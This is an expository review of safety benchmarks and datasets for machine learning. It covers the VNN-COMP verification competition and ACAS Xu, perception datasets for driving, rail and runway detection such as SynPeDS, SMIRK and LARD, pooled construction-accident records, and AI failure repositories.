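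The competition is attracting more entries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and a year later eleven teams entered thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track and scored 2,344 points. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. The public benchmarks probably helped, because they gave the researchers thousands of instances on which to test the assistant's code.

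### How the ACAS Xu benchmark aged

ACAS Xu is still one of the competition's benchmarks, with 186 instances, each with a 116-second time limit. Three tools solved all of them in 2026, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours on each network for which it proved property 1. The newer tools also ran on faster hardware, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

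The benchmark has lost some of its connection to aviation. Katz and colleagues specified properties 2, 3 and 4 for only 36 or 42 of the 45 networks, but the competition checks them on all 45, following later work by the same team. A counterexample on one of the added networks doesn't reveal a fault, because nobody had claimed that the property should hold there. Most of the 47 counterexamples must also concern property 2, whose violations the original team had judged acceptable. This doesn't affect a comparison of tools, but an aviation engineer would be wrong to treat the 47 counterexamples as 47 dangerous situations.

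The organisers are trying to keep the benchmark difficult. SuperSimple, which they use partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy, settled about half of the ACAS Xu instances. One newer benchmark contains versions of ACAS Xu and other networks that are equivalent to the originals but harder to verify. Two others, added in 2026, contain new kinds of questions about ACAS Xu networks. In one, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, while the next best tool settled 40. In the other, four tools found a counterexample in every instance.

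### Larger networks and more realistic changes

The National Academies committee, which based its account on the 2023 competition, has two criticisms. The first is that tools tested on small image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet lag far behind current vision systems. The second is that most image benchmarks test whether a slight change to the pixels can alter the network's answer. This matters for protection against attackers, but the committee thinks changes such as new weather are more relevant to most uses, and simple rules about pixels often can't describe them.

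The benchmarks in the 2026 competition answer parts of both criticisms. "Settled" in the table includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Network | What may change | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Photograph classifier with 138 million parameters | From one pixel to the whole image | All 18 proved |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 proved, leaving out ACT's claim |
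| YOLO | Cut-down object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | Every pixel, slightly | 66 of 72 proved |
| Distribution shift | Classifier of handwritten digits, joined to an image generator | The slant of the digit | All 72 settled |
| MetaRoom | Classifier of indoor objects | The camera's position or angle | 99 of 100 settled |
| Traffic signs | Classifier of German road signs | Every pixel, slightly | 36 counterexamples in 45, no proofs |

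The VGGNet16 result is the best answer to the complaint about size. This network has about 18 times as many parameters as SMIRK's pedestrian detector and works on full-size photographs. The benchmark was already in use in 2022, so the first criticism was slightly too strong even when the committee made it. But the benchmark has only 18 instances, and the transformer and the object detector are tiny versions of the networks engineers would put in a car.

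The answers to the second criticism are weaker. MetaRoom tests a realistic kind of change, but its examples are a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera shakes on a moving vehicle. In the distribution shift benchmark, a generator produces slanted versions of a digit, and the tools check the classifier on everything the generator can produce within set limits. The committee considers this approach promising for weather too. (Its chair, George Pappas, helped develop the approach with Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team.) A proof about generated fog would apply to real fog only if the generator could reproduce what real fog does to an image, and a verification tool can't check that.

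This problem would remain even if the tools could handle networks of any size. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "intruder directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "a person stepping out from behind a parked car". Researchers therefore start from a photograph of a known object and allow small changes to it, because they can define that set of images mathematically. The proof then covers only slight variations of one photograph, so it provides little evidence about how the network will handle a different pedestrian.

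Networks that are easier to verify are also less accurate. A benchmark introduced in 2026 uses classifiers trained to make proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the most accurate one labels 85 percent of the test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60 percent of the images that the label would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2/255, and it ran out of time on 14 percent. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, an engineer who wanted such a proof would have to accept a classifier that is at best 42 percent accurate.

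### Joint work and certification

Machine learning and formal verification researchers clearly both use the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team has published many of its methods at NeurIPS and ICLR. The developers of NNV and nnenum, two other competing tools, have published at Computer Aided Verification and NASA's formal methods symposium. CORA, another entrant, began as a tool for analysing physical systems that change over time. Safety engineers are much harder to find among the benchmark's users. No aircraft maker or regulator entered a tool in 2026, and most of the entrants came from universities.

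The clearest joint work happened when the benchmark was created. Katz and Barrett had previously worked together on automated solvers, while Julian and Kochenderfer had helped compress the ACAS Xu table. Kochenderfer had also worked on collision avoidance at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. All four were at Stanford when they wrote the Reluplex paper with David Dill, and they thank a US Federal Aviation Administration official for his comments. Later entrants could download the networks and properties without consulting an aviation specialist.

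Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, is an exception among the later participants. It contributed a benchmark in 2022 with the stated aim of strengthening ties between verification researchers and the aerospace industry. The benchmark's networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a joint project in which Collins and EASA, the European aviation regulator, used the same application to study how formal methods could help meet certification objectives.

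DARPA had a smaller role than it did in speech recognition. The National Academies committee credits the agency's Assured Autonomy programme with a "pivotal role" in advancing verification, but doesn't connect the programme with any shared dataset. The 2026 competition report acknowledges research funding from a different DARPA programme, the US Air Force and other agencies. Two companies paid for the computing. No sponsor sets VNN-COMP's tasks. Entrants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which belong in the main track, which may help explain why so many of the questions suit tool builders better than safety engineers.

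There is some evidence of adoption in practice, but none involving a certified product. Cofer, who works at Collins, includes α,β-CROWN, NNV and other leading VNN-COMP tools in a proposed toolbox for aviation. He and two colleagues also used Marabou, a later tool from some of the Reluplex authors, to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which the designers had not intended.

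In 2023, an international committee of aviation experts was still drafting AS6983, a certification standard for machine learning. Cofer thought that formal methods could help justify even highly critical uses of a network if the network had a few well-defined numerical inputs, as ACAS Xu does. He didn't expect complex networks, such as those that process camera images, to meet the same requirements yet.

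## Driving, rail and runway datasets built with safety requirements

Verification tools can't yet prove much about networks that process camera images, so safety engineers still depend on test data for components such as pedestrian detectors. The usual benchmarks aren't well suited to this, partly because the standard scores leave out pedestrians who are partially hidden. Several European projects have therefore written safety requirements first and then produced images to match. Most of these images come from simulators, so a good result on them may not carry over to a real road.

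### KI Absicherung and SynPeDS

The largest project was KI Absicherung (German for "AI assurance"), which ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Its goal was to work out how to verify the safety of the neural networks that automated cars use to perceive their surroundings. Bär's *KI Absicherung*, a participant's account, lists 24 partners from industry and academia, four external partners and a budget of 41 million euros, including 19.2 million in funding. The yearly budget was several times what public funders spent on TREC, although producing data was only part of the work.

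*Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, reports that networks fell short of the usual safety expectations, such as detecting more than 99 percent of pedestrians, and that a single averaged score didn't show where they failed. The article suggests finding the limits within which a network is good enough. For example, engineers might rely on the network only for people who are between 50 centimetres and 2.5 metres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden.

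A person stepping out from behind a parked car would start outside these limits. But designers who have a written limit at least know they must handle the case some other way, perhaps by making the car slow down near parked cars.

To find such limits, engineers need to know exactly how tall, how far away and how hidden each person in an image is. KI Absicherung's main source of such images was SynPeDS, a set of computer-generated street scenes. Stauner, Blank and colleagues say in *SynPeDS* (2022) that they designed it to support a systematic safety analysis of pedestrian detection. One of them, Korbinian Hagn of Intel, reprints the paper in his dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the source of the details below.

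The project drew up an ontology, an organised description of what can vary in a street scene, and used it to identify the factors likely to affect a detector and to define the operational domain. After an initial phase, the builders also used the ontology to choose which human figures and objects to include, and they derived the metadata from it.

Each pedestrian has more than 50 metadata entries, including the direction the person is facing, how much of the body is hidden and by what, and how strongly the person's colours contrast with the background. A simple measure of posture is the difference in height between the shoulders and the toes, which is small for someone lying on the road. Other entries record the sun's position, the weather and the wetness of the road. Because the images come from a simulator, even a completely hidden person has an exact label.

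The metadata also give each pedestrian's position relative to the car and on a map of the scene, so an engineer can judge whether that person is relevant to emergency braking. This helps in rating severity, as the National Academies committee wants, but the engineer must still work out how much harm a missed detection would cause.

In the project Stauner and colleagues describe, firms such as Accenture Song Content and BIT Technology Solutions supplied images in batches, and users asked for changes. The number of human figures grew from 13 to 89, or to 52 not counting changes of clothing. The sixth batch added rain-soaked roads and sun glare, the eighth added night scenes, and the ninth met specific requests about contrast and materials. Safety considerations entered mainly through the ontology and users' requests. The process resembles TREC, where participants' findings also improved the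 next dataset.

The builders didn't know how realistic the images had to be, so they used both a video game engine with its quality settings turned up and slower software that simulates the physics of light.

The advantage of a simulator is clearest in the team's work on posture. In real street images, a crouching person may also be far away, badly lit or half hidden, so it is hard to tell why a detector missed them. The team made a separate set of about 4,000 training images and 5,300 test images that combined chosen postures with different clothing, positions, camera angles and sunlight, so a tester can change one factor and hold the others fixed. SynPeDS as a whole also includes people lying, crawling and sitting, whom the team could not find in PedX, a real dataset with labelled poses. But the figures in SynPeDS move their arms less than the people in PedX.

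The published dataset leaves out the first two batches and part of the seventh. Stauner and colleagues don't claim that it is complete or unbiased. They offer it for studying how well data cover the relevant conditions, which is a more modest purpose than proving that a detector is safe.

The project also produced a second synthetic dataset, which Grau and Hagn (2023) describe in *VALERIE22* as part of an effort to understand which features of a street scene affect a network's performance.

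### Following one SMIRK requirement

SMIRK's builders published a complete safety case with their images, so outsiders can trace a requirement from the original hazard to the test result. Borg and colleagues did the work in a two-year project with six Swedish organisations, all of which took part in the hazard workshop. Semcon, an engineering company, led the development of the network with help from the research institute RISE, and another company, Infotiv, ran the final tests. Reviewers from the participating organisations formally inspected the system and data requirements.

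For example, to address the hazard of a missed pedestrian, the team required the whole system to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From this they derived a requirement for the recognition component, which must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a stationary pedestrian four seconds away is about 78 metres ahead.

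One of the resulting measurable requirements is the 7 percent limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. The team's table links this limit to a requirement that the data include every type of pedestrian in the operational domain. The team identified eight types and placed a figure of each in 616 scenarios, giving the dataset 4,928 scenarios in total. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it walks along the road towards the car or away from it.

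In the final test, SMIRK missed at most 3.2 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, well below the limit. The test used three figures held back from development: a woman in business clothes, the child and a construction worker.

An assessor can check each of these steps, but the step from "every type of pedestrian" to eight pedestrian figures is weak. The team took its list from the simulator's catalogue of objects instead of traffic observations or accident statistics, so the data cover only the types of pedestrian that the simulator's makers had included. The catalogue contains no girls, for example, and all of its construction workers are men.

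Another requirement calls for partly hidden pedestrians. SMIRK's road has no objects that could hide a person, so the testers counted people as hidden when they were partly outside the picture. This is a fair test for an empty road, but an engineer who reused the images for city driving would learn little about pedestrians hidden by parked cars, even though the documentation lists hidden pedestrians as a tested group.

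The team also had to limit its tests of the whole system. Combining all the chosen positions, speeds, angles and figures would have produced 2,430 encounters with pedestrians. The 25 it simulated include every pair of values at least once, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car. A failure that occurs only when three particular values combine could therefore go unnoticed.

### Staging dangerous situations with real cameras

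Datasets recorded with real cameras aren't limited to what a simulator's catalogue contains, but nobody can safely record a child running in front of a speeding car. Builders of real datasets have to stage dangerous situations, and the precautions they take affect the data.

In *Safety-driven data labelling platform to enable safe and responsible AI* (2021), from a Swedish project, Yu, Scheidegger and Bakker of the company Asymptotic AI observe that developers usually label objects with standard boxes that don't reflect road-safety requirements. They based their own labelling guidelines mainly on European and US crash-test programmes, an international programme that assesses the safety of roads, and a database of accidents. They also discussed the requirements with safety experts.

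Their guidelines add information about where a vehicle is going. The labellers' software records the vehicle's distance from the lane markings, its heading and its speed, which engineers can use to calculate whether a collision is likely. On a rural road, for instance, an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line triggers a medium warning about 100 metres before the two cars would meet. The warning becomes critical at about 45 metres, when there is roughly a second left to react.

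Engineers test a vision program by calculating warnings from the boxes it draws and comparing them with those calculated from the cars' measured positions. Badly drawn boxes caused many of the false alarms counted against SMIRK's network, but in this test such a box counts little against the program if the warning is still correct.

*CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach in a simulator. It recreates three scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, including one in which a pedestrian walks out from behind parked cars. The car's own camera detected the pedestrian in only 14 percent of the frames, but early enough to prevent 66 percent of the collisions. A score that counted frames would have made the detector look almost useless, because the pedestrian was hidden for much of each run.

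For the Swedish recordings, professional drivers staged accidents at AstaZero, a test track. Yu and colleagues recorded 71 runs at city crossings and 93 head-on encounters on rural roads, including some harmless versions for comparison. The drivers went at half speed in the city scenarios and quarter speed in the rural ones, stopping just before the cars would have hit each other, and the team then sped up the recordings. The images show real cars, but they lack the tilting and shaking of a car in an emergency because the drivers braked gently from low speeds.

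*RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) is a German railway dataset with recordings of amateur actors on and near the tracks of a test centre in Görlitz. To protect the actors, the train always moved away from them. The individual images are suitable for training a detector, but a system can't learn from the sequences what it looks like to approach a person.

Tagiew and colleagues come from the research centre at Germany's Federal Railway Authority, a computer vision company and a university. They expect developers to build person detection for driverless trains by applying machine learning to shared datasets. Main-line and urban railways have different rules, so their engineers have developed similar control systems in parallel, but a person on the track looks much the same on both. Automated metros in closed tunnels don't need person detection, but on open lines the software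 has to take over the driver's job of watching the track.

The team used an ordinary colour camera partly because EU rules allow a simpler approval process if an automated system has "similar functions and interfaces" to the human driver it replaces, and a camera is more like an eye than a laser scanner is. The safety standards cover accidents but not suicides. The team still recorded people lying on the rails, since a detector has to find them whatever their intentions. The actors included children, older people and people with walking difficulties. Some wore warning jackets, and one wore a kangaroo costume.

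The actors agreed to let the team publish their faces unaltered. Datasets from public streets often have faces blurred for privacy, and a network trained on them could learn to look for blurred patches instead of people. Yu and colleagues had to anonymise the 38 hours of film they recorded on public roads, so their data could have this problem.

RailGoerl24 has 12,205 images and 33,556 labelled people, but they all come from 61 sequences filmed at one site on one day, with no night scenes. If each sequence counts as one trial, then by the rule of three, even a detector that made no errors could only be shown to have an error rate below about 5 percent. The data can help developers train a detector and find its weaknesses, but it can't show that a driverless train is safe.

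### LARD and the boundary of an operational domain

The link to certification is closest in aviation. Engineers at Airbus and several French research organisations wanted to study how to certify a camera system that helps an aircraft land. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) explains that such a system might be necessary if airliners fly with a single pilot, who could not do everything a landing requires. ("ODD" stands for operational design domain, another name for an operational domain.) The team found no public dataset, so they defined the system and created the images themselves.

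*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of images of runways as seen from an approaching aircraft. Most of the images in the first version are synthetic, and the rest are hand-labelled frames from films of real landings. Ducoffe and colleagues also released the program that generates the synthetic images. The dataset has an explicit operational domain, a cone of positions from which an aircraft might approach the runway.

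*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that parts of the first version's operational domain were wrong. The domain included positions no real landing would involve, and it covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic. The new version has about 110,000 images from 260 airports and covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway. All the images show good weather by day, because some of the image generators can't produce anything else. As with SMIRK's pedestrians, the available software partly determined what the operational domain contained.

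Bougacha and colleagues labelled each runway as inside the domain or in a band just outside it. They trained one detector only on the runways inside the domain and another on both groups. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding runways and penalises false detections.

| Runways that count as correct | Detector trained inside the domain | Detector trained on both groups |
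|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain only | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| Both groups | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| Extended score | 0.688 | 0.698 |

The better detector depends on whether a runway just outside the domain counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. To reduce this effect, the team introduced the extended score in the last row:

e-mAP = max over J of mAP(I ∪ J)

Here I is the set of runways inside the domain, and J is any subset of those in the outer band. The score uses the J that gives the detector the best result, so it largely avoids penalising a detector for its behaviour near the boundary.

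This makes comparisons between detectors more stable, but a safety engineer may need to know about that behaviour. The detector trained only inside the domain still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the outer band. An aircraft could therefore leave the conditions its detector was trained for and keep receiving plausible detections. It would also need a second detector to check whether it is still within its operational domain.

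### How well synthetic images predict real performance

The SynPeDS paper has some of the best measurements. The team trained the same type of network on four datasets and tested it on images from other datasets. SynPeDS, Synscapes and images from the game Grand Theft Auto V are synthetic, while Cityscapes, the source of CityPersons' images, is real. The scores below are for people only and come from the version that Hagn reprints. Each score is the overlap between the area the network marks as people and the area people really occupy, as a percentage of the total area covered by either.

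| Training data | A2D2 (real) | BDD100K (real) | Cityscapes (real) | India Driving Dataset (real) | Mapillary Vistas (real) | SynPeDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Theft Auto V | 47.3 | 47.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 76.2 |
| Synscapes | 15.0 | 21.5 | 73.4 | 43.5 | 20.6 | 69.2 |
| SynPeDS | 42.9 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 58.7 | 53.0 | – |
| Cityscapes | 45.8 | 46.7 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 65.0 | 71.8 |

As training data, SynPeDS gave worse results for people than Cityscapes did on all five real datasets. It also did worse than the video game data on four of them, even though its builders designed it for pedestrians. They think the game data did better because it had more human figures. When they added the batches of SynPeDS to the training data one at a time, the score for people on Cityscapes rose from 41 to 73 percent as the number of figures went from 13 to 89. But each batch also added more images,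 and some added new weather or lighting, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the figures. SynPeDS did better when the team scored 11 types of object together, with the best result of the three synthetic datasets on three of the five real ones.

Some of the loss would have occurred without any synthetic images. The network trained on Cityscapes scored 78.5 on Cityscapes but 45.8 on A2D2, another real dataset. The network trained on SynPeDS scored only three points lower than that on A2D2. Changing the streets shown can reduce a network's score more than switching from synthetic to real images.

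A safety engineer would be more likely to use SynPeDS as a test, and the last column is the most informative for that use. The network trained on Synscapes scored 69.2 on SynPeDS, close to the 71.8 of the network trained on Cityscapes. On A2D2, the Synscapes network scored 15.0 and the Cityscapes network 45.8. A developer who had tested both only on SynPeDS would have thought them about equally good and might have put the much worse one in a car. The three networks tested ranked in the same order on SynPeDS as on A2D2, BDD100K and the Indian dataset, but three networks are too few to establish that SynPeDS rankings are reliable.

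Hagn is more optimistic and writes that, with improved synthetic images, the gap between synthetic and real data no longer significantly affects the testing of perception systems. The scores above don't support this for SynPeDS as a whole, but his other experiments show that engineers can narrow the gap. When he and a colleague added the flaws of a real camera lens to synthetic images and adjusted them to match real ones, a network trained on the result did over 7 percent better across datasets. He also used synthetic images to study what makes pedestrians hard to see, such as low contrast, and improved a detector's performance on real pedestrians by giving such cases more weight in training. This is good evidence that synthetic images can help engineers explain a detector's failures, which is easier than predicting how often it will fail.

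SMIRK has no comparable measurement because its builders tested it only in the simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. The objects it had to ignore were plain grey shapes such as cubes and pyramids. Borg and colleagues say one of their main lessons was how much a simulator limits the value of such negative examples. SMIRK's low rate of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how it would react to an animal or a traffic cone.

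A detector trained on synthetic images from one source can do poorly even on synthetic images from another. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on images from five sources. The one trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had learned the look of that simulator's runways. The detector trained on all five sources did best on average. Using several simulators seems an easy precaution, but all the test images came from the same five sources, so the comparison doesn't show how the detector would do in a real landing.

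### Use after publication

| Dataset | Builders | Images | Safety information | Terms of release | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPeDS | German industry and research consortium | Synthetic | Over 50 entries per pedestrian, derived from an ontology | Public, except two batches and part of a third | Hagn's dissertation; work on the software continued in another German project |
| SMIRK | Six Swedish companies and research organisations | Synthetic | Requirements traced from hazards; full safety case | Non-commercial licence | Extended by the University of Gothenburg |
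| Swedish labelling project | Asymptotic AI, with a vehicle from Chalmers University | Real, partly staged | Collision warnings, lane position, heading and speed | Undecided in October 2021 | Further projects planned by the same company |
| RailGoerl24 | Railway research centre, vision company and university | Real, staged | Scenarios chosen with railway safety rules in mind | Open | Builders invite others to extend it |
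| LARD | Airbus, Thales and French research organisations | Mostly synthetic | Position inside or just outside the operational domain | Open | Several studies of new methods |

All five projects combined different kinds of expertise while creating the data. SMIRK is the clearest example of joint work, because the same people held the hazard workshop, built the network and tested it.

There is less evidence of shared use, though LARD has more than the other datasets. Bougacha and colleagues list work that uses it, including a detector designed for runways, a study of attacks on detectors, a method for attaching statistical guarantees to detections and a study of how to explain a detector's decisions. Machine learning researchers already work on most of these kinds of problem, and Bougacha and colleagues note that most such studies treat the data and the operational domain as fixed. A researcher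 can use LARD in this way without asking a safety engineer whether the domain makes sense.

AI Sweden hosts the SMIRK images, and its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* lists two uses of them, both by SMIRK's own team. The page also describes MoreSMIRK, a University of Gothenburg extension that adds 104 sequences with several pedestrians crossing at once. The work on classifying crossings in *PCICF* required these sequences. The extension goes beyond SMIRK's operational domain, which allows only one pedestrian, so the original safety case doesn't cover it. AI Sweden offers the files to its partner organisations, and the non-commercial licence would prevent a carmaker from using them to develop a product.

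The Swedish labelling project had trouble at an earlier stage, when preparing to release its data. *Safety dataset for training and validation of AI perception functions*, a description of the test-track work by the traffic-safety research centre SAFER, promised a first version of a public dataset. When Yu and colleagues reported in October 2021, they had finished the labels but were still looking into a licence and somewhere to host the files.

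None of these projects reports that a result obtained on its data has entered a certified product. Bougacha and colleagues write that LARD's definition of an operational domain has supported many efforts to certify AI, which would be a step towards adoption, but they are assessing their own dataset and name no approved system. RailGoerl24 has an unusually direct connection to a regulator through the research centre at the Federal Railway Authority, but Tagiew and colleagues state that their paper is not an official guideline of that authority.

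## Pooling accident and failure records

The builders of driving and railway datasets had to simulate or stage dangerous situations. Companies already have records of real accidents and near misses but rarely share them with outsiders. Some have agreed to pool their records through a neutral party, and models trained on the pooled records can predict injuries better than models trained on one company's records.

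### Why companies hold records back

Sharing safety records carries risks beyond the legal and competitive ones that apply to any operating data. A near-miss report is evidence that the company knew about a danger, and an accident report may describe an injured worker's health. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, report that industrial reliability data are often proprietary and sensitive, which leaves academics with little to analyse.

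Companies that want to share also face a practical problem, because each records different variables and names its categories differently. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, finds similar obstacles to collecting records of AI failures: hesitant organisations, few incentives, voluntary participation and inconsistent categories.

Aviation has reduced some of these problems through its reporting rules. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that operators in the United States must report accidents but need not report less serious incidents unless an authority asks. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system, which dates from 1976 and has over a million reports. For AI, the paper suggests that regulators could waive penalties for companies that disclose a problem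 before its severity is determined.

### The SafetyAI council

Tixier and Hallowell write in *Safer Together* (2023) that the construction industry had no comparable pool, so they and their colleagues founded the SafetyAI council in 2020. Its members are large organisations in construction, oil and gas, and electricity transmission and delivery. They send their safety records to the council's research team, which had nearly a million by the time of the study. Most of the records describe near misses and observations rather than accidents.

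The team first translates each company's categories into a common set. A program then reads the written description of each accident and extracts its "attributes", which are features of the work that someone could have observed beforehand. From the sentence "worker tripped on a cable when carrying a 2x4 to his truck", it extracts cable, object on the floor, lumber and light vehicle. The team uses about 90 attributes, which make the records anonymous and apply equally well to a building site and an oil rig.

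Only the research team can see the pooled records, so companies can't see each other's, but every member receives the research results. This arrangement deals with the problems of competition, privacy and incompatible categories. It probably does less about liability, because each company still has its original reports and a court could demand them.

### Pooled models against company models

Tixier and Hallowell tested whether pooling improves predictions, using 57,262 accidents that nine companies, working mostly in North America, recorded between 2000 and 2022. The smallest contribution was 1,965 accidents and the largest was 19,298, about a third of the total. The models had to predict five outcomes from the attributes: injury severity, body part affected, injury type (such as a cut), accident type (such as a fall) and energy source (such as gravity).

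The team found 50 combinations of company, industry and outcome with enough data for a comparison. For each, they set aside a random 20 percent of the company's accidents and trained a model on the rest. They trained other models on pooled records, either from all nine companies or from a single industry, and also combined the forecasts of company and pooled models. They tested every version on the accidents they had set aside.

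Accuracy would have been a poor measure. About 68 percent of the injuries needed only first aid, so a model that always predicted "first aid" would be right 68 percent of the time and miss every serious injury. The team instead used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a category such as "fracture", precision is the share of the model's fracture predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual fractures that the model finds. The scores here run from 0 to 100.

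Pooling improved the score in 41 of the 50 combinations, by 4.4 points on average and by 15.3 at most. These figures overstate the benefit because the average leaves out the nine combinations in which pooling didn't help, and because each comparison used the best of up to ten pooled or combined versions, which will sometimes win by luck. When the team averaged the scores over companies, only 48 of 150 pooled or combined results beat the company models, and another 31 came within two points.

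The pooled models had a harder task because they chose from 2.26 more categories on average. One oil and gas company had enough data to predict only two types of accident, "exposure" and "struck", while the pooled model could also predict falls, overexertion and workers getting caught in something.

The table gives the difference in F1 score between the best pooled or combined version and the company models, averaged over companies.

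| Outcome | Construction | Electricity | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | −3.5 | +3.1 | −2.4 |
| Body part | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| Type of injury | +3.5 | +10.0 | +3.1 |
| Type of accident | −5.8 | +2.0 | −6.0 |
| Energy source | +4.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Pooling did not help with severity in two of the three industries, which is disappointing because severity is half of the definition of risk. Companies may draw the line between a minor and a serious injury in different places, and giving their categories the same names wouldn't fix that. The gains for energy source are less convincing than the others because no company had recorded it, so the team's program extracted it from the same descriptions as the attributes.

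Tixier and Hallowell also expect pooled models to help small companies that have too few accidents to train their own. This is plausible but untested, because every company in the experiment's test had also contributed to the training data. A better test would leave one company out of the pool and predict its accidents. Both researchers belong to the SafetyAI team, and nobody outside it can repeat the work without access to the records.

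### A public dataset of construction accidents

*Building Safer Sites* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSDataset, a dataset anyone can download, built from the public records of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. It has over 50,000 construction incidents and over 100,000 inspection and violation records from 2013 to 2022. Each incident comes with a written description and details such as the weather, the location and the worker's job. Identification numbers link incidents to inspections, and inspections to violations.

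Ou and colleagues point out that earlier datasets, including the SafetyAI pool, lack inspection and violation records, but they don't discuss gaps in their own dataset. For example, the fields they describe don't include hours worked, so a state with many accidents may simply have a lot of construction.

They report only their own uses. In one, they compared models that predict how severe an injury was on a five-level scale. The best language model, GPT-4.1-mini, was right 83.5 percent of the time, and the best conventional model 82.4 percent. The language models read descriptions of the accidents, which may mention how badly the worker was hurt. If so, the task is partly reading comprehension, and the score doesn't show how well the models would predict severity before work starts. SafetyAI's attributes avoid most of this problem because they describe only what someone could have seen beforehand.

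Ou and colleagues also used the data to study prevention. They compared inspections that followed a complaint with other inspections, after matching the two groups on firm size, industry, region and past violations. Incidents at the same site within 90 days were 17.3 percent less likely after a complaint inspection, and they conclude that these inspections help prevent incidents.

The matching can't account for anything the records leave out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain such a result completely:

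E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

RR is the ratio of the likelihoods in the two groups. If 17.3 percent is a relative reduction, incidents were 1/0.827, or about 1.21, times as likely after the other inspections, and E is about 1.7. A hidden factor would therefore need to be associated with both the type of inspection and later incidents by a ratio of at least 1.7. Candidates are easy to find. For example, some of the other inspections may have happened because the site had just had an accident, and such sites may be more dangerous to begin with.

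### A repository for AI reliability data

DR-AIR, the repository that Zheng and colleagues created, is about failures of AI systems. Its builders are mostly statisticians and engineers, and they hope it will help machine learning and reliability researchers communicate. They describe six datasets:

- 126 entries from the AI Incident Database, of which 72 concern reliability and 29 of those involve deaths or injuries
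- 252 results from experiments on how well two learning algorithms cope when some categories are much rarer than others
- failure counts for an image classifier under deliberate attack
- simulated errors in a car's camera and lidar software, which show how a mistake in one part spreads to another
- disengagements of self-driving test cars in California, when the car or its driver ended autonomous driving
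- collisions involving such cars

The disengagement data are the most useful for estimating risk because they include exposure. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, and each car's monthly mileage is public too. Researchers can therefore model the expected rate of disengagements for car i on day t as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day and λ₀(t) is the rate per unit of distance. Without xᵢ(t), a company that doubled its testing would seem to have become less reliable. In data from December 2017 to November 2019, λ₀ fell for both Waymo and Cruise.

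Zheng and colleagues interpret this fall as an improvement in the AI systems. It could also mean that the human drivers became more relaxed about when to take over. Collisions depend less on the driver's judgement, but collision records identify only the company, not the individual car.

People who built the DR-AIR repository also produced most of the earlier studies of these datasets, so it has so far mainly collected one group's work in a convenient place. Zheng and colleagues say it lacks data on gradual deterioration, such as tyre wear, which is common in machines, and on failures of hardware such as graphics processors. They ask other researchers to contribute.

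### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers far more kinds of failure. McGregor (2020) says in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that he modelled it partly on the US aviation database, which distinguishes accidents from incidents. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it counts as an accident if it burns someone. He attributes part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to shared records, although aircraft and training also improved.

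Aviation's entries combine flight-log data with the findings of expert investigators. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports, which volunteers submit and editors group into incidents. It had more than 750 incidents in 2024, and Atherton (2026), one of its editors, reports that its incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

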